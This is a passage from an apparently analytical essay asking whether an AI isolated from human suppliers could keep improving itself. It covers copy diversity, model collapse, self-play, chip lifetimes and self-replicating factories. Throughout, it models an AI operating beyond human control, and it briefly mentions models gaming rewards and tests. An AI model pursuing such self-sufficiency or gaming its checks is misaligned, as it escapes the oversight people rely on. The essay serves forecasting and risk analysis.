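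He also pointed out that some of the most important human inventions are institutions. In his view, one branch of Christianity broke up Europe's large kin groups into small monogamous families, which changed how whole societies worked. "I'm not sure an AI would have thought of that," he said. But by his own account no person thought of it either, and the practice spread over centuries because of its effects. A population of AIs might find something similar if it contained many groups with different rules and had enough time to see which groups did well.

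### The treadmill without copying errors

Henrich's treadmill equation gives only a rough illustration of what exact copying would change, because he designed it for people learning crafts. If computers copy every skill exactly, α (the copying loss) is zero, so skill never erodes and N copies gain β(0.577 + ln N) in each round.

In Henrich's model, β measures the variation that imperfect copying produces. Exact copying removes that variation, so for an AI, β has to stand for something else, such as the spread of results when copies of the AI deliberately try new methods. With β defined that way, the equation gives the following gains.

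| Independent copies | Gain in each round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6β |
| 1,000 | 7.5β |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4β |

Going from a thousand copies to a million makes progress only about twice as fast, because the model uses only the best attempt in each round and assumes that outstanding attempts are very rare. In Kremer's model, where everyone can use everyone else's ideas, the same increase would make progress a thousand times as fast. The equation for software progress, with a λ of 0.6, gives a factor of about 63.

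Henrich's and Kremer's models also assume independent attempts. If a million copies all try the same thing, they achieve no more than one copy would, so the effective population is one. Real copies fall between these extremes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. A developer can also give each copy different instructions.

### How varied are the answers?

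*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar different language models' answers were to 100 open-ended questions. The average similarity ranged from 71% to 82% across pairs of models, where identical answers would score 100%. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper reported that the answers formed just two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

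Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the models also produced 36 other images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The variety was equivalent to 6.2 equally common images across all the answers, and 1.9 across those that kept to a single metaphor. Of the twelve topics the researchers tried, time drew some of the least varied answers.

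Schaeffer and colleagues found that the similarity scores exaggerate how alike the answers are. The original paper counted two answers as converging if they scored above 80%, but between 20% and 32% of answers with clearly different ideas also scored that high. Answers in the original data passed the threshold two to three times as often as those did, so some real sameness remains. Neither paper compared the models with people, many of whom might also give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the instructions, which an isolated AI could do for its own copies.

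Research ideas are closer to what an AI would need to improve itself. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model produced 4,000 ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates of earlier ones. New ideas became rarer as the model went on. The test may have undercounted them, because it discarded any idea that was too similar to even one earlier idea. The model is also now more than two years old.

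This sameness matters less in a very large population. Suppose a model comes up with a certain idea once in 10,000 attempts. If each copy tries once, a thousand copies have about a 10% chance of producing the idea, while a million copies will produce it about a hundred times. Adding copies doesn't help with ideas the model can never have. The population also has to recognise the rare good idea among all the common ones.

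### Voting and searching

The simplest way to choose among many answers is to take a vote, but voting works badly when the voters make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, then N copies are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million copies are equivalent to about 100 independent voters. Measured correlations are much higher. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had between 5 and 40 copies of a small model forecast events together, and found a correlation of about 0.7. The copies were never equivalent to more than 1.5 independent forecasters, and the group's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whatever its size. Mixing models from two companies raised the effective number of independent forecasters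 to about 2.3. The paper traces most of the similarity to a stage of training in which developers reward answers people prefer, so a different training method might reduce it.

Using many different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same items were worth only 2.2 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Better models may therefore be less useful for checking one another, although they make fewer mistakes.

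Models can make the same mistakes without reasoning alike. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of the same model on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The copies failed together far more often than expected by chance, mostly because some situations were harder than others. People would also tend to fail together on the hardest questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right on a multiple-choice test, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who could check the answers would have done far better than the vote.

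The same is true of copies. Suppose that the quality of their attempts follows an ordinary bell curve, with a correlation of 0.7 between any two copies. A million copies that vote are worth 1.4 independent ones. If the AI can instead test every attempt and keep the best, the million copies do as well, on average, as about 150 independent ones, roughly a hundred times as many as with voting. The value of a large population of copies therefore depends heavily on how easily it can test its ideas. A computer can check a proof with very little computation, whereas testing a new way to train AI can take an expensive experiment, and lucky results can mislead the AI, as they did in Epoch AI's test.

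### When do more agents help?

Copies can also divide a job among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of models, teams and tasks. Each team had the same total compute as the single agent. On a financial analysis task that divided easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team scored lower than one agent, by 39% to 70%.

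Teams lost time and information when agents had to explain their work to one another. They also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain. Similarly, in the totem-pole experiment, one student with four sessions did better than four students with one session each. But one agent can use only a small part of a data centre at a time, so the alternative to running a million copies may be leaving computers idle.

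Simply adding agents brings diminishing gains, according to *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026). Varied reasoning reliably helped only when the different lines of reasoning were correct. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which performance levelled off or fell as teams grew.

The pattern of contact matters for AI agents as it did for Derex and Boyd's players. Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, had groups of language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as earth and water to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time made more discoveries than groups in which every agent was always connected to every other. The game is a limited test of invention. Its 720 elements combine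 in ways that reflect the real world, as *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) explains, so a model can guess many recipes from its training.

Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt one of the advantages Patel described, that AIs could meet everybody at once. Copies that share everything immediately may all follow the same promising line of work. An isolated AI could avoid this by keeping groups of copies apart for a while, though good ideas would then take longer to spread.

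### Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2026 two companies used teams of agents on much larger jobs, both of which involved formalising a mathematical proof. This means rewriting the proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. A formal proof has to include even the steps that mathematicians leave out because they seem obvious.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models formalised the theorem in 11 days. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics apart from a one-line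 statement of the theorem.

Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University. It keeps a shared map of all the statements in a proof and which depend on which, so an agent can see what others have finished and what is ready to work on.

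The agents also checked one another's work. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning, and the second agent gave up its planned proof. Copies of the same model can therefore find each other's mistakes, even though they tend to make similar ones. Checking a step is a different task from devising it, so a copy that might have made the same error can still notice it.

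Anthropic later tried a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast. They had no internet access and no researcher directing them, and they used an ordinary shared database instead of Prove2Me. But we can't attribute the whole speed-up to the number of agents, because they ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the first formal proof.

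### The classification of finite simple groups

The second project was even larger. In mathematics, a group describes a kind of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a formal proof 43.1 million lines long.

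People did more of the planning here than in the Fermat project. The agents began with a blueprint, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) credits 31 human contributors. According to a Chinese press account, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

Together, the projects show that copies of one model can divide up a body of knowledge too large for any one person to master. This weakens Sandberg's argument that a project needs more and more experts as knowledge grows. Each copy can specialise in one part of the problem for a few hours and move to another, without years of training. For work that can be divided this way, a physically isolated AI isn't isolated in the way that mattered for Tasmania. But it still lacks suppliers, and the division of labour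 Hanson describes includes making goods as well as knowing things.

### Following a proof and finding one

The projects are much weaker evidence about invention, because in both the agents followed a proof that people had already found. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians had written out. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, praised the achievement but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. A known proof shows which intermediate results are worth proving, and the computer confirms each one as soon as an agent succeeds. An AI trying to improve itself would have to choose its own intermediate goals, and it might not know for weeks whether one had been worth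 the effort.

Axiom's project did require some new mathematics. The work revealed 34 notable problems in the published record, the most serious in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a step in a 1986 proof was false. The system helped repair the gap with a new theorem, but it worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the repair drew on work Solomon published in 1976.

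Another project gives better evidence that AI can make discoveries. Anthropic reports that Claude found a new result while working on a problem about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Claude then had other agents review the proof, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. The extra agents mainly tested a discovery Claude had already made, so the case shows how copies can make an invention more reliable. None of these projects tested whether copies also make inventions more frequent, which would require giving the same unsolved problems to teams of ten, a thousand and a million agents.

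## Can an AI keep learning without information from outside?

Claude's agents had to download 54 papers before they could call their result about the Riemann zeta function new. An AI cut off from outside information, but with working computers and a power supply, would have only what it had already stored, though that could be a great deal. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That much text takes up roughly 60 terabytes and fits on a few large hard disks.

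The Tasmanians and the Inughuit kept their knowledge in memory. Once the Inughuit who could build kayaks had died, nobody could look up how they had done it. An AI could reread the instructions in its archive unchanged after a thousand years. But written instructions leave out much of what experts know. The metalworkers of Saga built furnaces that did not work, and from them learned what their Dutch manual had left out. An isolated AI could read the same manual but could not practise on a furnace.

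### Model collapse

Because computers copy files exactly, an AI does not lose stored text the way people lose crafts. But it can lose knowledge if it trains each new model on text that the previous model wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset as large as the original, trained the next model on that dataset, and so on. They then had the models continue a passage about medieval church towers. The output of the first model trained on generated text mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation, the output was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

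When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare information disappears first. Suppose only one sentence in a dataset of a million records a certain fact. Even if a model learns exactly how often everything occurs, there is a 37% chance that the million new sentences it generates will not include that fact, and the next model then cannot learn it. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has been lost is about 84%. The makers of barbed spears in Henrich's hypothetical example could also die out by chance.

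Keeping the original data prevents most of the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's training, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models avoid collapse if each generation trains on the original data plus everything generated since. In the simple mathematical case it analyses, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulate.

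Later work is less reassuring about quality. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on such a growing dataset do worse than models trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an analysis in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. But an isolated AI could undo model collapse by discarding the generated text and training again on its archive, whereas the Tasmanians had no archive to return to.

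An archive only prevents decline. To improve, an AI has to produce material better than what it started with, so it needs a way to tell good material from bad. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. Without checking, the images degraded badly. When a checker threw out the unrealistic ones, the digits eventually looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

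That improvement came from the checker, which had information the first generator lacked. In the mathematical model, retraining gradually moves the generator towards the checker's judgments, including its mistakes, so the gains level off or reverse unless the checker is perfect. An isolated AI has no better-informed source to consult, so it needs tests that give the right answer without depending on anyone's knowledge.

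### What made AlphaGo Zero work

The game of Go has such a test, because the rules determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with the rules, random play and no human games. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. Before each move, the program used these estimates to search through possible continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

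After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. Both of the defeated programs had learned from human games, so in this case the lack of human knowledge did not slow the learner down for long.

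This was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so a move has the same effect in training as in a real match, and because the final score is an exact test of success. Simulation also makes practice fast. A person playing three games a day would need almost 4,500 years to play 4.9 million.

In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky asked why general problem-solving should be any different, since human civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play" and did not learn from aliens. But civilisation also had the physical world to practise on. People could learn that a boat was badly built when it sank, without needing a simulator. His comparison is a good answer to the claim that a learner needs teachers, but not to the claim that it needs something to test its ideas against.

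### Language models that set their own problems

Programming also has an easy and exact test, which is to run the program and check the result. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs and inputs, which a computer ran to get the outputs. The model then had to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. It got no reward for setting a task that it always or never solved. For other tasks, the less often it solved them, the more reward it got for setting them.

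Larger models gained more from this practice. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on tests of programming and mathematics. Two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. The "zero" in the title means that the models received no extra training data. They had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, as an isolated AI would have.

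The results are worse when nothing checks the answers. In a system called R-Zero, a model writes mathematics problems for itself and treats its own most common answer to each as correct. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, and that the model began to get worse after three or four rounds. Voting among copies of a model is unreliable for the same reason, since the most common answer can be wrong.

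Liu and colleagues at Meta tried to fix this with 20,000 stored documents. Their model reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, then tries to answer the question without seeing the passage. The table shows average scores on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Model | Before practice | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
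| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

The better of the two methods without documents achieved between about half and four-fifths of the gain. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-improvement requires an outside source of information. For a forecast about isolation, however, the documents count as inside information, because they were on a disk before practice began. The experiment shows that a model benefits from going back to human writing, but not that it needs a continuing supply. The same applies to *Search Self-play* (2025), where the model that sets the questions uses a search engine to find information it hasn't memorized, because an isolated AI could search its own archive.

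These experiments were too short to show whether the gains would last. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer one in formal mathematics and explains why such systems usually level off. The model that sets the problems earns a reward when they are hard but solvable, and it learns to get the reward by making them pointlessly complicated. By the end, more than 80% of its problems required proving a statement of the form "A or B", and the conclusions had become long and convoluted. Practising on them did not help with the real problems.

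The researchers addressed this by having a third copy of the model score each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the system had not yet solved. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a model nearly a hundred times larger solved with four tries at each. Still, the solve rate seemed to be approaching a ceiling only about 7% higher than with ordinary training. The system also had outside help. The target problems came from human mathematics, and the researchers wrote the scoring instructions after reading many bad problems and working out what was wrong with them. An isolated AI would have to notice that kind of failure itself.

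In principle, an AI need not run out of new theorems to prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that the number of theorems a self-play system has proved can grow exponentially if the theorems are sufficiently well connected to one another. But most possible theorems interest no one, so the number proved is a poor measure of progress.

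### The exponent of matrix multiplication

OpenAI's work in 2026 is better evidence that AI can discover important mathematics that a computer can check. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. The answer has n² entries, so the exponent cannot be below 2, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be exactly 2.

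OpenAI's system proved in 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable, which other researchers have since proved in their own ways. In November it released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. The November proof starts by assuming that a faster method exists, then uses that method to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until the network is smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI also had the value of the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean.

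Nearly everything in the AI's training data on the subject would have suggested an answer other than 9/4. A model that could only rearrange what people had written would probably not have reached 9/4, and without an exact check there would have been good reason to doubt the result. Errors can go unnoticed without such a check, and in October OpenAI withdrew three of the collection's algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalised, because of a sign error.

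People still supplied the questions. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and sorted the results into 372 groups. Each result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro on average, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An archive of human mathematics contains far more than 4,000 open problems, so an isolated AI would not soon run out of them. Outsiders also built on the results. OpenAI's October proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one, and Pass (2026) then did so in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. An isolated AI would have to do such follow-up work itself.

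Maier points out that the theorem will not change practical computing, because it concerns how the amount of computation grows as matrices become extremely large. The theorem therefore does not improve the AI's own machinery, even though training an AI consists largely of multiplying matrices. An AI can succeed at a task that a checker can verify without getting what it needs.

### The Goodhart Singularity

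Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies this to an AI that improves itself inside a data centre. He expects that its scores on its own tests would rise while its ability at tasks in the outside world would hardly change.

He claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and argues that AI companies have very little material on which a model could practise most jobs. People have written a lot about negotiating and running companies, but these texts describe the work rather than record someone doing it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because a programmer's work consists of text and much of it is public. He says that learning more efficiently would not help with the other jobs if the relevant data do not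 exist.

Reed also doubts that an AI could simulate the missing information. To simulate a job realistically, it would need to know what success at that job looks like, and sometimes nobody knows yet. For example, what customers want becomes clear only when they choose between real products, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Even in programming, tests can mislead. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept for a well-known set of software problems.

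He admits that part of this is a guess, but several results support it. In Yi and colleagues' mathematical model, a generator takes on its checker's errors. The problem-setter in Bailey and colleagues' experiment learned to earn its reward by setting useless problems. In Epoch AI's research test, the models repeated their training runs until they got a better score by chance.

However, Reed is arguing against the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. Recursive self-improvement needs less than that. AI research is mostly programming and measurement, and an isolated AI can see the results of its own training runs. Even if Reed is right about curing Alzheimer's disease or winning elections, the AI might still get steadily better at building AI.

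Reed also underestimates how well an AI could test itself using an archive. It could train a model only on what people had written before 2000, give it a few later papers on some subject, and see how well it predicts the experimental results in other later papers on that subject. Those results came from real experiments, so the AI cannot have built its own mistakes into them. Reed says that researchers cannot compare ways of learning without a varied set of real problems, and an archive of human science contains thousands. These problems would eventually become unreliable as tests, because an AI that tries enough methods on the same questions will find some that happen to suit those questions.

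There is also evidence that a model can become a better learner without any data about the world. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two untrained models. One wrote small computer programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The first earned a reward for programs that extended what the second had recently been learning. Although neither trained on real data, the second got steadily better at predicting English text, images, music and speech. It also learned simple new tasks, such as reversing a string of characters, from a few examples.

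They explain this with an equation for a model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

E is the error that no model can remove, and N is the size of the model. D_u is how much the model has learned about patterns that turn up everywhere, such as repetition and nesting. D_c is how much it has learned about facts that could have been otherwise, such as the boiling point of a particular compound or the name of a river. The other letters are constants. A model can increase D_u on its own, so an isolated AI could keep shrinking the last term. But increasing D_c takes information from the world, so in isolation the term B/D_c^β stops shrinking.

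If this is right, isolation limits what an AI can know about the world much more than how well it can learn. An AI that spent years improving its learning methods might pick up biology or business unusually fast once it regained contact with the world. Reed doubts this, and the evidence against him is still limited. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and for text and code, training on artificial sentences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play. The researchers also chose some training settings by checking performance on real text and DNA.

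### Where can an isolated AI check its own work?

The test of success differs from field to field, and so does the progress an isolated AI could make.

| Field | What tests an idea | Progress without outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker | Could continue indefinitely |
| Programming | Running the program | Good where the goal is exact, weaker where users must judge |
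| AI training methods | Training runs scored on stored data | Possible, with a growing risk of fitting the tests |
| Chip design | Simulators based on factory measurements | Good for existing manufacturing methods |
| Biology and medicine | Experiments and trials | New hypotheses, few of them confirmed |
| Manufacturing | Making the product | Plans that nobody has tried |
| Institutions and markets | People's behaviour over years | Very little |

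Chip design falls in the middle. A computer can check that a new circuit gives the same results as an old one, and simulators can estimate its speed and power use. A post in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve, which relies on automatic scoring, also improved the design of Google's AI chips. But a simulator's accuracy depends on the measurements used to build it. If an AI proposed a transistor made of a new material, it would have no measurements on which to base a simulation.

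An AI can learn a lot of biology from stored experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. An isolated AI could find many more patterns in such data, but it could not find out whether a new drug works. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, even after laboratory and animal tests.

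The boundaries between these fields can move. The physical laws that govern chemistry are well known, but exact calculations take impossibly long for all but the smallest molecules. Better algorithms would let an AI replace some experiments with calculation. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) nevertheless predicts that, where exact checks are missing, existing human knowledge of the physical world will limit such systems until AI can collect its own measurements.

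Making chips is harder to work out by calculation alone than designing them. The calculations would have to cover hundreds of steps in a real factory, where a trace of dirt or a slightly worn part can ruin a wafer. Engineers find most of these faults by running wafers and examining the failures. An isolated AI could therefore design a better processor than the one it runs on and still not know how to make it.

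## How long would the hardware last, and could an AI replace it?

If an AI lost its suppliers but kept its electricity, it could keep improving its software only as long as enough of its chips worked.

### How often do AI chips fail?

Critics of AI spending often repeat that AI chips last "three years at the most" under heavy use. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced this claim to an anonymous investor's post that quoted an unnamed Google architect. Another common figure, a failure rate of 9% a year, comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faulty memory 72 times, a rate of about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. But Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Meta counted interruptions, not dead chips. After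 most memory faults, a chip switches to a spare row of memory and works normally once it restarts.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports how many chips staff had to replace in a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. Two replacements are too few for a good estimate, and the true H100 rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. The chips ran at about half their capacity on average, and AI companies work theirs harder. The count leaves out an initial testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced faulty hardware, but an AI in an established data centre would already be past that stage.

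Some chips last much longer than three years. Zeoli reports that Google and Microsoft have withdrawn chips from their cloud services seven to nine years after launch, although the chips still worked. Companies replace working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who thinks AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, while the companies that own it spread the cost over five or six. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, rightly separates that dispute from whether a chip still runs. An isolated AI could not buy better chips, so only the physical life of the ones it had would matter.

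Failure rates rise with age, especially where cooling is poor. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, ran from 2012 to 2019 with cold air blowing up through stacked cages of chips. According to Goedecke, more than 95% of chips in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the chips nearest the cold air still worked, compared with a little over 60% of those at the top of the same cage. Oak Ridge's engineers traced many of Titan's failures to corrosion in a resistor on the circuit board, so the processors were often fine.

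### What if nobody replaced the chips?

Suppose that 9% of an AI's chips failed permanently each year. The share still working after t years would be 0.91^t, so half would be left after about 7.3 years. If better software doubled each chip's output every year, the AI's effective computing capacity would still grow by a factor of 0.91 × 2, or about 1.8, each year. When half of the chips had failed, the rest would be doing about 80 times as much work as all of them did at the start.

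This result depends mostly on the assumption that software efficiency doubles every year, which might not hold on fixed hardware. But software gains of only about 10% a year would make up for losing 9% of the chips each year. The loss would matter more for the largest training runs, since an AI with half as many chips needs twice as long to train a model of a given size with the same methods.

Parts other than chips also fail. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites an IBM report that 2% to 5% of the hardware in its AI systems failed each month, with many of the faults needing repair by the supplier. The table shows what would happen if an AI permanently lost machines at various rates.

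| Machines lost | Half are gone after | Yearly software gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69 years | 1% |
| 9% a year | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 2% a month | 2.9 years | 27% |
| 5% a month | 1.1 years | 85% |

The first row is too optimistic, because no electronics would keep failing at such a low rate for decades. The last two rows are too pessimistic for any site where someone can make simple repairs. The spread between them suggests that repair matters more than chip durability.

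### Power, cooling and repairs

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand chips. Fifty needed only a restart or similar fix. The other eight required replacing one AI chip, two network cards and five ordinary central processors. When a central processor fails, every AI chip in that server stops until somebody replaces the processor.

AI can already help find such faults. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that diagnoses broken machines. The system cut downtime by 18.3% on machines with graphics processors and 16.1% on those with Google's own AI chips. But a technician still has to open the machine and change the part. An AI without people would need robots for this, and robots wear out too. The AI could make its supplies last longer by taking working parts from broken servers, running its machines cooler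 and keeping some switched off as spares.

The worked example also leaves out the building and its power supply. Pumps and fans fail, cooling systems lose fluid, and backup batteries last perhaps ten to fifteen years. A gas-fired power station needs fuel every day, and most nuclear reactors need it every year or two. Solar panels need no fuel and can last for decades, but a 100-megawatt data centre would need roughly ten square kilometres of them, along with batteries for the night and someone to maintain the system. An AI cut off from all outside supplies could therefore lose power long before its chips failed.

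### A factory that copies itself

To last indefinitely, the AI would have to make replacement hardware and the machines that produce it. In engineering, a production system's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. A machine shop that can make 90% of its own machinery by weight has 90% closure and has to buy the rest.

In the summer of 1980, NASA and university researchers designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself, described in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into metals, glass and other materials, and workshops would turn these into parts for another factory. If each factory made one copy a year, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years.

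The factory did not need to make everything. At 96% closure, each 100-tonne copy needs 4 tonnes of parts from outside, so each tonne of imports supports 25 tonnes of new factory. At 99% closure, it supports 100 tonnes. But at any closure below 100%, imports have to grow as fast as the number of factories. The 1,023 copies made in ten years at 96% closure would need 4,092 tonnes of imports. A sealed site that had stored 40 tonnes of the necessary parts could make only ten copies.

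Chips are among the hardest parts for a factory to make for itself, because the equipment for making them is far larger and more complicated than the chips, but they are also among the easiest to store. The silicon in an H100 weighs less than two grams, so 4 tonnes of silicon could be enough for more than two million of them. A well-stocked factory might therefore run for a long time before it had to make its own. A stockpile helps more with controlling robots and machine tools than with recursive self-improvement, because an AI that kept adding computing capacity would use it up much faster.

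Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013). Their first machines on the Moon would be simple and unable to copy themselves fully. People would operate them from Earth, and each generation of equipment would make a larger share of the next. In their model, as little as 12 tonnes of deliveries over about twenty years could lead to a fully self-sufficient industry. The result depends on guesses about how much each generation could make, and nobody has built the first generation yet.

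The closest thing to a self-copying machine in everyday use is the RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in Britain in 2005. It prints many of its own plastic parts, but people buy the motors, circuit boards and metal rods and assemble the printer by hand. A bacterium, by contrast, can make a complete copy of itself from sugar and a few salts in under an hour. So something very small can achieve full closure, but engineers have no comparable way to make a computer.

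An isolated AI would not need chips as good as today's best. Intel made its 2004 Pentium 4 without extreme ultraviolet light, and the chip had about one-ninetieth as many transistors per square millimetre as an H100. Chips like that would be slower and use far more electricity for the same work, but software that doubled in efficiency each year would make up for a ninetyfold difference in about six and a half years. Factories in 2004 still needed very pure chemicals, precise lenses and hundreds of specialised machines.

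### How many people does modern technology need?

If the AI had people to help it, how many would it need? Published estimates differ by a factor of millions, partly because they answer different questions. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti estimated 110, the group size at which settlers who share tasks have just enough working hours to survive. Their industry would be fairly simple, and they could not make advanced chips. Elon Musk has suggested a million people for a self-sustaining city on Mars. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining the technology of the day would take between 100 million and a billion people.

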